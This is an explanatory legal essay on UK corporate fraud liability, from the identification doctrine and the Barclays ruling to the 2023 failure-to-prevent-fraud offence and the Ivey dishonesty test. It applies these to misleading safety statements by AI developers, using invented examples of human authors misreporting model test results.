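# UK failure-to-prevent offences and senior manager accountability as alternatives to proving intent

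## Why has it been hard to convict large companies of fraud in the UK?

Under UK law, failure-to-prevent offences and senior manager accountability rules can hold an organisation, or one of its managers, responsible for wrongdoing without proof that the organisation's leaders intended it. Parliament passed the criminal rules between 2010 and 2026, after prosecutors found it very hard to convict large companies of fraud and similar crimes under the older law. AI developers played no part in that history, but the rules may matter to them because they make many claims about the safety of their models, and the people who rely on those claims can seldom check them.

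### Safety statements

A safety statement is anything an AI developer tells customers, investors, officials or the public about how safe a model is, how the developer tested it, or what safeguards it has or will have. A salesperson might assure a hospital that outside doctors have tested a model for dangerous medical advice. A chief executive might promise a minister that the company will not release any model before finishing specified tests. In law, such a statement is a "representation". The Fraud Act 2006, whose wording Lord Justice Davis (2018) set out in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor*, covers express and implied representations of fact or law, including those about a person's state of mind. A promise can therefore fall within the Act if the person making it does not intend to keep it.

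A company can mislead people even if nobody can prove that any of its leaders meant to. Suppose a model fails two of twelve safety tests, and the testing team records both failures deep in a long report. A product manager, late for a launch, summarises the report in a paragraph that omits the failures. A press officer turns the paragraph into "passed rigorous safety testing", and the chief executive repeats the phrase to investors. The investors have been misled, but the testers didn't write the claim, the press officer and the chief executive didn't know about the failures, and the product manager may honestly have thought they were minor.

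The incentives of people at the top of an organisation make this worse. In *Introducing a failure to prevent fraud offence* (2024), its assessment of the new offence's likely effects, the Home Office pointed out that they will be tempted to ignore something they know is wrong when the organisation is not harmed by it, or even gains. A chief executive who half suspects that the summary is too optimistic has good reason not to ask for the full report.

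### Whose mind is the company's?

Many offences do not require prosecutors to prove a company's intent. Courts in England and Wales convicted companies and other organisations more than 5,000 times in the year to September 2020, about 0.6 per cent of all convictions, according to the Home Office's *Reform to the identification doctrine* (2023). Most of these convictions were for breaching environmental, trading or health and safety rules, where the prosecution often needs to prove only that the breach happened.

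To prove fraud by false representation, a prosecutor must show that a person acted dishonestly, knew that the statement was or might be untrue or misleading, and intended a gain for someone or a loss (or risk of loss) to someone else, so carelessness is not enough. A company has no thoughts, so a court can convict it of fraud only by treating a person's state of mind as the company's. The rules for deciding which person's state of mind counts are known as attribution.

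The leading case on attribution arose from a special offer at a Tesco supermarket in Northwich. In September 1969 the store displayed a poster offering Radiant washing powder for 2s 11d. A pensioner could find only packets at the full price of 3s 11d, paid it, and complained to an inspector. An assistant had run out of the reduced packets the evening before and put out full-price ones without telling anyone. The store manager had written in his daily record that all special offers were in order, but he had not checked the shelf. Magistrates fined Tesco £25.

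In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), Tesco relied on a defence in the Trade Descriptions Act 1968. A business could escape conviction by proving that the offence was due to the act or default of "another person" and that the business itself had taken all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence. The House of Lords had to decide whether the manager of a Tesco shop was "another person" or counted as Tesco itself. He ran one of several hundred stores, and above him were a branch inspector, an area controller, a regional director and the board. The Lords held that he was another person and quashed the conviction.

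Lord Reid, one of the five judges, reasoned that when someone senior enough acts, the law treats that person as the company itself rather than as its agent, and "his mind which directs his acts is the mind of the company". This covers the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers. It doesn't cover subordinates who carry out their orders, even if they have some discretion in doing so. Lord Reid allowed one extension, for a person to whom the board delegates part of its management functions, with full discretion to act independently of its instructions. Within the limits of that delegation, the person also counts as the company. This rule is called the identification doctrine, and the people who meet its test are the company's "directing mind and will", a phrase from a 1915 shipping case.

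The case was an odd basis for a rule about guilty minds, since the pricing offence did not require one. Hansard (1971), the official record of parliamentary debates, contains an early complaint from the MP Mr Fletcher-Cooke, who said in May 1971 that nobody had expected a large concern to "escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister, Mr Ridley, saw no need to act.

Judges loosened the test for some purposes. In a 1995 appeal from New Zealand, two investment managers had secretly bought a large stake in another company without disclosing it as the law required. Their employer argued that it had not known of the purchase. The judges treated the managers' knowledge as the company's, because otherwise the disclosure law would have been useless. Criminal courts in England, however, declined to extend this approach to crimes of dishonesty, and prosecutors discovered how strict the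 older test could be in a case about a bank.

### The Barclays ruling

During the 2008 banking crisis, Barclays raised £4.4 billion from investors in June and £6.8 billion in November to avoid a government rescue. Investors linked to the state of Qatar were among the most important. Barclays stated in its June prospectus that it was paying them a commission of 1.5 per cent. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes serious fraud and bribery in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, alleged that these investors had insisted on 3.25 per cent, and that executives had disguised the difference as a £42 million fee for advisory services. It alleged that a second advisory agreement, for £280 million, served the same purpose in the autumn. The SFO charged the bank itself with conspiracy to commit fraud, and named its chief executive, finance director and other senior executives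 as conspirators.

Mr Justice Jay dismissed the charges against Barclays in May 2018. The SFO asked the High Court to revive them, and Lord Justice Davis refused in November. Both judges assumed for the sake of argument that the SFO's allegations were true, so they had to decide only whether the executives' dishonesty would legally count as the bank's.

Davis's answer depended on who had the power to conclude the deal. The executives had wide freedom to negotiate with the Qatari investors, but the board had reserved the final decision on raising capital for itself and a finance committee, on which outside directors were to outnumber executives at every meeting. An executive who needs a committee's approval for a deal answers to somebody else, and so fails Lord Reid's test. The SFO would have had to show that the executives had "entire autonomy to do the deal in question". Davis contrasted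 an earlier civil case in which a board had left one transaction wholly to its chairman, so his knowledge counted as the company's.

The SFO's own case was that the executives had hidden the purpose of the advisory agreements from the board and the committee. Such deception made the company harder to convict, because the less the board and the committee knew, the less the company could be said to have known.

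Davis thought this was right. He reasoned that if the SFO's argument succeeded, a bank whose board had been tricked would be as guilty as one whose board had approved the scheme. The bank would have been guilty of conspiracy even if the committee had grown suspicious and stopped the deal. He also noted that the SFO was prosecuting the individuals anyway, and that innocent shareholders would in practice pay any fine. The first two points are strong, but the last is weaker because shareholders pay the fine in every corporate conviction, including one where the whole board took part in the crime.

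The ruling rested on assumed facts, and the executives vehemently denied dishonesty. Fountain Court Chambers, the chambers of the bank's lead counsel, reported in February 2020 that the last three individuals on trial had been acquitted. The case therefore does not show that a guilty bank went free. It did establish that a prosecutor may have to look higher than a major bank's chief executive and finance director, who were not senior enough for their alleged dishonesty to count as the bank's in two capital raisings worth more than £11 billion in total.

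### Why size helps

In a firm with two directors, the person who writes a misleading brochure is quite likely to be one of them. That director has nobody higher up to deceive, so convicting the firm is hardly more difficult than convicting the director. The Home Office concluded in 2023 that prosecutors could already deal effectively with small and medium-sized businesses. In a bank or a supermarket chain, the people who know the facts work several layers below the people who count as the company, and each new committee or reporting line separates them further. Under this doctrine alone, an AI developer whose board committee approved every major safety document would be in much the same position as Barclays if an executive misled that committee.

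Davis saw "some force" in the complaint about size, but he also defended delegation. He thought that the board of an international company cannot follow its daily business, and that it would be wrong to presume that it delegates to avoid prosecution. The Home Office was more suspicious, and warned that a company could escape liability by making its lines of authority artificially hard to trace. Delegation gives a company the same protection whether or not it is meant to avoid liability.

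It is hard to say how many prosecutions the doctrine has prevented. The Home Office wrote in 2024 of "numerous cases" of fraud and false accounting in which investigators could not prosecute companies that appeared to have benefited. Yet a year earlier it had expected its own reform of the doctrine to bring few extra court cases, and described the crimes the reform targeted as rare but very harmful. When the Ministry of Justice asked for views in 2017, 75.9 per cent of respondents agreed that the doctrine made it harder to hold companies to account for economic crime.

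### What the Law Commission ruled out

In November 2020 the government asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law of England and Wales, to look at alternatives. The Commission published an options paper in June 2022. The paper sets out possible reforms and rejects some others, but makes no recommendations, according to the Commission's summary, *Corporate Criminal Liability*.

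The most far-reaching idea that the Law Commission rejected was the American rule, under which a company can be guilty of any crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and with the intention of benefiting the company. This rule would have removed the need to tie the crime to the company's "directing mind". The Commission objected that it would change English law fundamentally, that it had been criticised in the United States itself, that few of those consulted wanted it, and that England lacked safeguards on how prosecutors would use it. The Commission thought an Australian approach, which lets a court find intent in a "corporate culture" that encouraged or permitted the crime, was promising but unsuitable as a general model.

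The Law Commission kept two main ideas for tackling fraud. The first was to widen attribution so that crimes by senior management would count as the company's. A variant would have automatically included the chief executive and chief financial officer in senior management, apparently in direct response to the Barclays ruling. The second idea was a new offence of failing to prevent fraud. The Commission would not extend that offence to all crime, because employees hardly ever commit some crimes, such as sexual offences, for their employer's benefit, and regulators can already enforce corporate duties on matters like workplace safety. Its project page, *Corporate criminal liability*, lists ten options in all, including fines without a criminal trial and compulsory reports on anti-fraud measures.

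It also warned that Parliament should not create a failure-to-prevent offence merely because prosecutors believe companies are complicit but cannot prove it. There must be a good independent reason to expect the organisation to have had prevention procedures. On this view, the offence punishes the separate fault of poor prevention and should not be a fallback for when prosecutors cannot prove dishonesty among senior managers. The warning applies to any attempt to use these offences against misleading safety statements.

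### From bribery to fraud

The failure-to-prevent model was twelve years old by then. Under section 7 of the Bribery Act 2010, an organisation commits a crime when an "associated person", such as an employee or agent, pays a bribe to win or keep business for it. The prosecutor does not have to show that any director knew about the bribe. The organisation can defend itself by proving that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Davis described this as a variant of an older technique, the statutory defence that the company has to prove, and gave *Nattrass* as the example. Tesco's due diligence defence in that case is thus a forerunner of the modern offence, and the case also supplied the doctrine that made the offence necessary.

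The Criminal Finances Act 2017 applied the failure-to-prevent model to organisations whose staff or agents criminally help others to evade tax, with separate offences for UK and foreign taxes. The Home Office factsheet *Corporate failure to prevent tax evasion* singled out banks and other financial institutions. Parliament adapted the model to them by not requiring prosecutors to prove an intention to benefit the bank, because a banker who helps a client hide money serves the client first and the bank only indirectly. It also changed the defence from having "adequate" procedures to having "reasonable" ones.

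The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 created the third failure-to-prevent offence, which covers fraud. The government had considered administrative fines instead, but the Crown Prosecution Service preferred a type of offence it already knew from bribery cases. The Act also widened the rules for attributing economic crimes to companies, along the lines of the Law Commission's other main option. Neither change abolished the identification doctrine, and the law firm Travers Smith notes that it also survived further legislation in 2026.

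Prosecutors and regulators therefore have three ways around the problem. The first is the offence of failure to prevent fraud, which took effect on 1 September 2025, according to *Failing to prevent tax evasion and/or bribery* (Kendall, Mansfield and Mikhael, 2025). It makes a large organisation liable for certain frauds by its associated persons unless it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the second, an attribution rule in force for all offences since 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits a crime within the scope of their authority, the organisation is guilty of it too. The third applies in financial services, where the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) allows regulators to penalise a named manager who did not take reasonable steps to avoid a breach in their area of responsibility.

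## What does the offence of failure to prevent fraud require?

Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes a large organisation guilty of a crime when a person associated with it commits fraud, intending to benefit the organisation or one of its clients. The prosecutor must prove this fraud, called the base fraud, including that whoever committed it was dishonest. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that a director or senior manager ordered the fraud or knew about it, so the question that decided the Barclays case doesn't arise. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable prevention procedures, or that it wasn't reasonable to expect it to have any.

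The Act required the government to publish guidance on those procedures. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), also explains the elements of the offence and illustrates them with invented cases. It is advisory, so a court may disagree with it.

### Large organisations

The offence applies to companies, other incorporated bodies and partnerships, including foreign ones. It covers NHS trusts and incorporated charities. It does not cover police forces or government departments, according to *Offence of 'failure to prevent fraud' introduced by ECCTA* (2024), the Home Office web page that accompanies the guidance.

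An organisation is large if it met at least two of these conditions in the financial year before the fraud:

- more than 250 employees
- more than £36 million turnover
- more than £18 million in assets

The employee figure is a monthly average of people with contracts of employment, so a company that relies on freelancers may count as smaller than its total workforce suggests. Because the test uses the previous year's figures, a standalone company that first passes two of the thresholds in its 2026 financial year cannot commit the offence until its 2027 financial year. The government's *Explanatory Notes* to the Act refer instead to the year in which the fraud takes place, but the Act clearly specifies the year before.

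A parent company has to add its subsidiaries' figures to its own, wherever in the world they operate. The Act sets two versions of the money thresholds for groups. The "net" version leaves out dealings between companies in the same group and uses the usual £36 million and £18 million. The "gross" version includes those dealings, so its thresholds are higher, at £43.2 million and £21.6 million. Take an imaginary software group with a small British parent and two subsidiaries abroad:

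| | Employees | Turnover | Assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK parent | 80 | £12m | £6m |
| US subsidiary | 130 | £26m | £7m |
| Indian subsidiary | 60 | £8m | £2m |
| Group total (gross) | 270 | £46m | £15m |
| Gross threshold | over 250 | over £43.2m | over £21.6m |

If £5 million of the turnover consists of payments between the three companies, the group's net turnover is £41 million, which is also above the net threshold. The group has too few assets on either measure, but it meets the employee and turnover conditions, and two conditions are enough. The British parent is therefore a large organisation, although it would not have met any condition on its own.

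Every subsidiary in such a group is also in scope, as the law firm Clifford Chance's *Final countdown to new corporate criminal offence* notes. But a subsidiary that is too small to qualify by itself has a narrower liability. It commits the offence only if one of its own employees commits a fraud intending to benefit the subsidiary. A fraud by its sales agent, or one meant only to help a client, would not be enough.

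The Home Office estimated that the offence would cover up to 24,900 organisations, not counting public bodies such as NHS trusts. Well over 99 per cent of businesses are small or medium-sized, but large ones account for almost half of turnover and almost 40 per cent of employment. Ministers can change the size thresholds or remove them by regulations, without a new Act.

### Associated persons

An organisation's employees, agents and subsidiaries are automatically its associated persons. Anyone else who "performs services for or on behalf of" the organisation is also an associated person while doing so. They do not need a contract with the organisation, so a subcontractor several steps down a supply chain can be an associated person of the company at the top. A firm that only supplies goods is not an associated person. Small firms that fall outside the offence themselves can still be associated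 persons of their large customers, and the Home Office warns them to expect new contract terms as a result.

The person must also commit the fraud while acting in the relevant role. An employee who defrauds a neighbour outside work does not expose the employer to prosecution. An agent who sells for several companies is associated only with the one they are representing at the time.

External lawyers, accountants, valuers and engineers are usually not associated persons. According to the guidance, this is because they provide services *to* the organisation, whereas an associated person provides services on its behalf. For example, a company is the customer of an accountant who advises it on its tax bill, while a sales agent who pitches its product to a hospital acts on its behalf. The Act's wording draws this distinction less sharply than the guidance, since in ordinary English an accountant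 also performs services "for" a client.

Under the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions*, which sets out its common approach with the SFO, contractors and consultants can be associated persons in some circumstances. The guidance directs prosecutors to look at how the relationship worked in practice and to give little weight to anyone's title or contract. A law firm that a company sends to negotiate with investors might therefore count, particularly if it has the authority to sign the deal.

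Corporate groups need separate rules because a parent and its subsidiary are different legal persons. A parent can be liable if the subsidiary itself commits the base fraud, intending to benefit the parent or clients whom the subsidiary serves on the parent's behalf. The subsidiary itself commits fraud only if one of its senior managers, or someone who counts as its directing mind and will, commits it, so the old problem of attribution applies again, this time to the subsidiary. A parent can also be liable for a fraud by an ordinary employee of the subsidiary, but only if the employee intended to benefit the parent.

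The guidance says that a parent company is not responsible for a subsidiary's frauds that are not intended to benefit the parent. This protection may be narrower than it sounds, because the Act covers benefits that are intended "directly or indirectly", and a fraud that raises a subsidiary's profits will usually make its parent richer too. Courts have not yet decided whether an employee who was thinking only of the subsidiary's sales also intended to benefit the parent.

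The guidance also had to be corrected on what a subsidiary is.

The November 2024 version used the ordinary company-law term "subsidiary", while the Act uses the wider "subsidiary undertaking", which can include a business that the parent controls in practice without holding most of the votes. The Home Office changed the wording in October 2025.

### Base frauds

Schedule 13 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* lists the crimes that can serve as the base fraud. In England and Wales they are:

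- fraud under the Fraud Act 2006, which a person can commit by making a false representation, by failing to disclose information or by abusing a position
- obtaining services dishonestly
- taking part in a fraudulent business run by a sole trader
- false accounting
- false statements by company directors
- fraudulent trading, which means carrying on a company's business for a fraudulent purpose
- cheating the public revenue, an old common-law offence that covers tax fraud

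The list for Northern Ireland is almost the same. Scotland's list contains fraudulent trading and the common-law crimes of fraud, embezzlement and uttering (passing off a forged document as genuine).

Helping someone else commit a listed crime also counts. In one of the guidance's examples, a company wants a bank loan to buy equipment. Its employee drafts a letter in which a client promises a series of orders, and the client signs it even though the client is winding up its business. The client has committed fraud by false representation, the employee has encouraged and assisted that fraud, and the employer can be prosecuted for failing to prevent the employee's crime.

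Conspiracy, the charge that Barclays faced, is not on the list. The *Explanatory Notes* explain that people can be guilty of conspiracy even if nobody carries out the fraud, whereas failure to prevent fraud requires that somebody actually committed one. If the conspirators carry out their plan, they also commit the fraud, and the organisation can then be liable.

Prosecutors can pursue the organisation without first convicting or even charging the fraudster. Miller (2025), in *Failure to Prevent Fraud*, suggests reasons they might not do so, such as a key witness who will not give evidence, or a suspect who has fled abroad or is in poor health. Without an earlier conviction, the prosecutor must prove the base fraud beyond reasonable doubt at the organisation's own trial. If the fraudster has already been convicted, the court will presume that the fraud took place unless the organisation proves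 otherwise.

Ministers can add crimes to the list by regulations, but only offences of dishonesty, offences similar in character to those already listed, or any of three money laundering offences. An offence of making careless statements is therefore unlikely to qualify.

### Intention to benefit

The associated person must intend to benefit either the organisation or someone they provide services to on its behalf, such as a client. This is wider than the bribery offence, which covers only bribes meant to secure business or a business advantage.

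Liability depends on what the fraudster intended at the time. If an accounts department inflates a company's profits to attract investors, the company can be liable even if nobody invests. It can also be liable even if a regulator would have made it pay the money back once the fraud was discovered.

Benefiting the company doesn't have to be the fraudster's main motive. The Home Office guidance gives the example of a salesperson who misleads customers to earn more commission. Because the commission depends on the company making the sale, a court can, according to the guidance, infer an intention to benefit the company. If courts accept this reasoning, the intention requirement will seldom be an obstacle in cases about sales or fundraising, because staff are rarely paid for deals that don't benefit their employer.

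The benefit can also be non-financial, such as an unfair advantage over competitors. The Act sets no minimum benefit, although prosecutors may decide not to bring a case if the benefit is trivial.

An organisation is not liable for a fraud meant to benefit its clients if the organisation was itself a victim or an intended victim. Without this exception, a bank could be guilty of failing to prevent a fraud against itself if an employee who serves a customer on the bank's behalf conspired with that customer to cheat the bank for the customer's gain. The exception does not apply to frauds meant to benefit the organisation, where it would hardly ever be needed. The Act does not define "victim", but the Home Office's view is that damage to an organisation's reputation when the fraud comes out is not enough to make it one.

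### The UK connection

The base fraud must be a crime under the law of some part of the UK. According to the guidance, this requires one of the acts making up the fraud, or the gain or loss, to have occurred in the UK. The organisation's nationality doesn't matter. A company based in California can be liable if an employee in London commits the fraud, or if an employee in California targets victims in the UK. Clifford Chance advises foreign companies to start by asking whether they sell to UK customers or have a representative or agent in the UK.

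A British company is not liable when its overseas staff commit a fraud that has no connection with the UK. The bribery offence is stricter because it also covers bribes paid abroad.

The Home Office has given two different accounts of when frauds that take place entirely abroad are covered. Its impact assessment says that for some offences it is enough that the fraudster intended a gain or loss in the UK. A footnote in the guidance says that the gain or loss must actually have happened there. The guidance is probably safer to rely on, since it deals with this exact point and refers to the legislation on jurisdiction, the Criminal Justice Act 1993. On that reading, a failed fraud can still be "intended to benefit" the organisation, but it may fall outside UK law if no part of it took place in the UK. What counts as a part is open to argument, for instance when someone abroad emails a false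 claim to a buyer in Manchester.

### Prosecution and punishment

The only penalty is a fine, which is unlimited except in the lower courts of Scotland and Northern Ireland. A conviction can also lead to exclusion from public contracts, which may cost some companies more than the fine. In England and Wales, prosecutors can instead offer a deferred prosecution agreement, a judge-approved settlement that suspends the prosecution while the organisation pays and reforms.

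The Crown Prosecution Service can bring cases in England and Wales, and its counterparts can do so in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The SFO can prosecute in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and some regulators can also prosecute. According to the guidance, private individuals and civil groups may also bring prosecutions in England and Wales, so a defrauded customer could in principle bring a case that the authorities had declined. The government was reviewing private prosecutions when the guidance was published.

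Public prosecutors must also be satisfied that a prosecution is in the public interest. The Crown Prosecution Service treats a history of similar conduct and a failure to report wrongdoing promptly as factors in favour of prosecution. Prompt self-reporting and evidence that a rogue individual acted alone weigh against prosecution. If the fraudster was a senior manager, prosecutors may be able to charge the organisation with the fraud itself as well as with failing to prevent it.

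No individual can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. The fraudster can be prosecuted for the base fraud, and so can anyone who encouraged or assisted it. But a director who ran an ineffective compliance department, or who chose not to ask questions, commits no crime under section 199. Some other corporate offences, including many under the Companies Act, make directors liable if they consented to the company's crime, connived at it or, in some cases, allowed it through neglect.

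### Three examples from the guidance

In the Home Office's timber example, an investment fund provider promotes a "sustainable" timber company whose environmental credentials are fabricated and whose timber comes from protected forest. The base fraud is fraud by false representation, committed by the member of the fund provider's staff who knowingly put the false information in its brochures. The timber company's own lies would not be enough, because it does not act on the fund provider's behalf. The intended beneficiary is the fund provider, which hopes to attract investors' money. The guidance gives no UK connection for this case, but it would be enough if staff prepared the brochures in the UK or investors lost money there.

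The laboratory example is about a company with no premises in the UK. A small British manufacturer sends its heating appliances to an accredited laboratory abroad, because buyers can get government grants only for appliances that are efficient enough. The laboratory's manager falsifies the results so that the appliances qualify. The manager commits fraud by false representation, intending to benefit the manufacturer, which is the laboratory's client. The international testing company that employs the manager could therefore be liable, even though the manager did not intend to benefit it. The case is connected to the UK because the manufacturer gains unfairly there. That connection would be much weaker if someone had discovered the false results before the manufacturer gained anything.

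In the third example, a company has a permit from the Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, to discharge limited amounts of pollution into a river, and must report how much it discharges. The head of its technical department falsifies the monitoring system, so the company pollutes more than it is allowed to and sends the agency false data. The technical head commits fraud by false representation, intending to benefit the company by sparing it financial penalties. The fraud is clearly connected to the UK because the agency that receives the false data is there.

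This last case shows that a false statement to a regulator can be a base fraud even if it deceives no customer or investor. The financial penalties matter, however, because the Fraud Act requires an intended gain or loss in money or other property. If the technical head had falsified the data only to spare the company embarrassment, avoiding embarrassment might count as a benefit to the company under section 199, but there would probably be no base fraud for the company to prevent.

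## Whose state of mind must still be proved?

Lawyers sometimes call failure to prevent fraud a strict liability offence, meaning one that requires no guilty mind, as the law firm WilmerHale does in *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026). The term fits the organisation, since the prosecutor doesn't have to prove what its directors knew or wanted. But the base fraud is a crime of dishonesty, so the prosecutor must still prove what some associated person knew, believed and intended. That person can be a junior tester or an outside sales agent, but the jury must be as sure of the fraud as if that person were on trial.

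Prosecutors have less to prove if the case never reaches a jury, because a company that negotiates a deferred prosecution agreement may accept that the fraud took place. Judging from bribery cases, WilmerHale sees a meaningful difference between such an admission and a contested trial, where the defence can test every element of the fraud.

### Fraud by false representation

The base fraud that best fits a misleading safety statement is fraud by false representation, under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A Clifford Chance briefing gives the example of a salesperson who dishonestly promotes a product with misleading claims about its environmental or other credentials. The offence requires a statement that is untrue or misleading. The other elements all concern the state of mind of the person who made it, who must have known that it was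 or might be untrue or misleading, acted dishonestly, and intended by making it to cause a gain, a loss or a risk of loss. According to the *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes*, the statement can be spoken, written or posted on a website, and nobody actually has to gain or lose anything.

Promises are a partial exception. The defence barrister Quentin Hunt writes in *Fraud by false representation* that a representation does not include a promise about the future. But a promise that the speaker doesn't intend to keep can fall within the Act, and prosecutors use section 2 in such cases. One of the charges set out in the Court of Appeal's judgment in *R v Vikas Sharma* concerned a statement to an investor about what Sharma would arrange.

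### Knowing and having reason to know

The words "or might be" extend the offence beyond outright lying, but they still refer to what the person actually knew. In 2013 the Court of Appeal quashed a man's fraud convictions because the trial judge had left this unclear. According to *R v Darius Augunas* (2013), a case summary from the LCCSA, an association of London defence solicitors, the judge had not told the jury clearly whether the test of knowledge was subjective (what the defendant knew) or objective (what a reasonable person would have known).

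Suppose a car dealer tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, but it has. If the dealer has noticed fresh paint on one door and thinks it may hide crash damage, the dealer knows the statement might be untrue. A dealer who sees the paint but doesn't open the repair file for fear of what is in it also knows this, because the fear shows awareness of the risk. But a dealer who never notices the paint has not committed fraud, even if any competent dealer would have noticed it.

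Hunt confirms that it doesn't matter what the defendant ought to have known. He describes a client who admitted making false statements to an insurer for gain but said he had made them by mistake. The court acquitted him of all charges.

In a civil case much like the closed repair file, reported by the law firm Macfarlanes, the judge treated it as settled law that deliberately failing to ask obvious questions, for fear of the answers, is dishonest. Civil courts require less proof than criminal courts, but dishonesty has the same meaning in both.

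### Dishonesty

The modern test of dishonesty comes from a dispute between a London casino and Ivey, a professional gambler who won £7.7 million there at cards over two days in August 2012. He and a companion had persuaded a croupier to turn certain cards round, supposedly for luck, so that tiny differences in the pattern on their backs would show him which cards were valuable. The casino refused to pay. Ivey argued that cheating requires dishonesty, and that he could not have been dishonest because he sincerely thought his method was fair.

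In *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), the UK Supreme Court decided that the gambler had cheated and that the casino didn't need to prove he had been dishonest. The court also changed the test of dishonesty, although it didn't need to do so to decide the case. Since 1982, juries could convict only if the defendant realised that ordinary honest people would consider the conduct dishonest. The court said this rule favoured people with warped standards. One earlier defendant had kept a bookmaker's overpayment and said he thought bookmakers were fair game. Under the 1982 rule, a jury that believed him would have had to acquit him.

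A jury now first establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts. The belief doesn't have to be reasonable, although it is harder to believe that the defendant held an unreasonable one. The jury then decides whether the conduct, given that belief, was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, regardless of the defendant's own standards. A visitor who doesn't pay a bus fare because he wrongly believes buses are free, as they are at home, is not dishonest, but someone who knows about the fare and doesn't pay because he thinks bus companies deserve to lose money is dishonest.

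The Supreme Court had not needed the new test to decide Ivey's case, so it was uncertain whether the test applied in criminal trials. In *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), an appeal by two people convicted of dishonestly taking money and property from wealthy, childless residents of a nursing home, the Court of Appeal held that it applies in all criminal cases. The court also stressed that the jury must consider everything the defendant knew, including, where relevant, the defendant's experience and intelligence. An expert will therefore find it harder than a beginner to persuade a jury that an obvious problem never occurred to them.

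### Gain and loss

Section 5 of the *Fraud Act 2006* limits gain and loss to money and other property. A gain can be temporary, and it includes keeping what one has, such as a contract that a customer would otherwise cancel. A scientist who exaggerates a result only to impress other scientists does not intend a gain in this sense.

The person must also intend the gain to come from the false statement. The LCCSA's *R v Stephanie Rae Gilbert* (2012) records that the jury must decide whether this link exists. The link is easy to see in a sales pitch, where the statement is made to bring in money. It may be harder to prove for a technical document that researchers, officials and customers all read, unless emails or other evidence show that its author had paying customers or investors in mind.

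### An invented model report

Suppose a large AI developer wants to sell a model to a British bank. The bank will not sign before reading the model report, a public document that describes what the model can do and how the developer tested it. The report states, "We tested whether the model could break into computer networks without human help, and found no such ability." But the software that the model needed to run commands crashed at the start of all forty trials, so the model scored zero, as any model would have. The report's author wants the bank to sign, so the intended gain is clear.

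The sentence is literally true, because the developer ran a test and found nothing, but it falsely implies that the test could have found something. The Act covers implied statements. *LLM let you down*, an article by the law firm CMS on civil claims over the mis-selling of AI, predicts that such claims will usually begin with what a seller implied, because a knowingly false express statement is "extremely difficult" to identify. But it also mentions a claim against Credit Suisse that relied partly on implied statements and failed at trial. In a criminal case, the prosecutor would have to show that whoever wrote the sentence realised what it implied and knew that this was, or might be, wrong.

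### The author knows that the test failed

The author committed the base fraud if the engineer who ran the test had told her about the crashes before she wrote the sentence. She would have known the sentence was misleading when she used it to win a contract, and a jury would have little difficulty calling that dishonest.

She might say she had a good reason, perhaps that a delay would have lost the contract to a less careful competitor. This excuse is about her standards of honesty, not the facts, so it does not help her under *Ivey*.

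She might also have been confident that the model would pass a proper test. Even if she was right, the sentence was misleading about the test the developer had run. The result could be different if she had written only that the model cannot break into networks, and this was true. Hunt points out that a person who dishonestly says something true, while thinking it false, can be guilty of attempted fraud but not of fraud. Section 199 requires a completed fraud, so an attempt would not be enough.

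Prosecutors can treat the words of a report as the representations of particular people, even if it appears in the developer's name. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R v Varley & Ors* (2019), prosecutors charged four Barclays executives with conspiring to make false statements in documents about the bank's fundraising, including its prospectus, although no court convicted them.

### The author suspects a problem and avoids asking

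Now suppose nobody has told the author about the crashes. She finds the score of zero odd, because an older and weaker model succeeded in six trials. She starts a message to the engineer, deletes it, and tells a colleague she would rather not know until the bank has signed.

This is probably a base fraud too. She didn't know that the test had failed, but she knew that it might have, and therefore that the sentence might be misleading. A prosecutor would need evidence like the deleted message and the remark to her colleague, because without it she could claim that she had never doubted the score.

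The Act sets no minimum level of doubt. A careful researcher knows that any test might have an undiscovered fault, so on a literal reading almost every scientific claim "might be" misleading. In practice, the requirement of dishonesty probably excludes most of these cases, because ordinary people would not call a researcher dishonest for reporting a result in which she had normal confidence. They may well call her dishonest if she hid a specific worry from a buyer. The author could have protected herself by writing that the model had scored zero and that she couldn't explain why.

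If she was writing several reports that week and failed to notice the odd score, there is no base fraud. She may have been negligent, and the bank has been misled just as badly, but neither makes her guilty.

### The author believes a flattering interpretation

For this version, suppose the test worked and the model broke into three of the forty networks. The author learns that descriptions of these three had been available online. She concludes that the model had memorised the solutions and has no real ability to break into networks, and she writes the same sentence as before. Nobody asks her colleagues, most of whom would find this conclusion far too generous.

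An employee who genuinely believes that what she wrote is true and gives a fair picture has not committed fraud. The UK Supreme Court said in *Ivey* that a person who genuinely believes a statement is entitled to an acquittal, unless they did something else that was dishonest. A genuine belief is a defence even if her bonus or her loyalty to the company strongly influenced it.

In the same judgment, the judges observed that people have an almost unlimited capacity to persuade themselves that what they do is excusable, and refused to accept this kind of self-deception as a defence. So the author escapes liability if she has persuaded herself that the model lacks the ability and that the sentence is fair, but not if she knows the sentence is misleading and has persuaded herself that everyone in the industry writes this way.

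A 1975 case discussed in *Ivey* shows how a jury can separate what defendants believed from whether they acted honestly. The defendants had applied for far more shares than they could afford, expecting to receive only some of them. They paid with cheques that their accounts could not cover, hoping that refunds would arrive in time. The trial judge told the jury to consider only the defendants' actual beliefs when deciding whether they genuinely believed the banks would honour the cheques, but to apply its own standards when deciding whether they had acted honestly overall.

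Juries don't have to accept a defendant's account. In a 1981 bank fraud case, the Court of Appeal explained that jurors must not infer that a defendant knew something simply because they would have known it themselves. They may, however, conclude that a person of the defendant's intelligence and experience could not have failed to see it. The author's expertise would therefore count against her. But interpreting test results often involves judgement, and the prosecutor would have to persuade the jury beyond reasonable doubt that no honest expert in her position held this view. A few outside specialists who found her reading defensible might be enough to acquit her. People who sincerely deceive themselves will therefore usually escape conviction, as will some who falsely claim to have done so.

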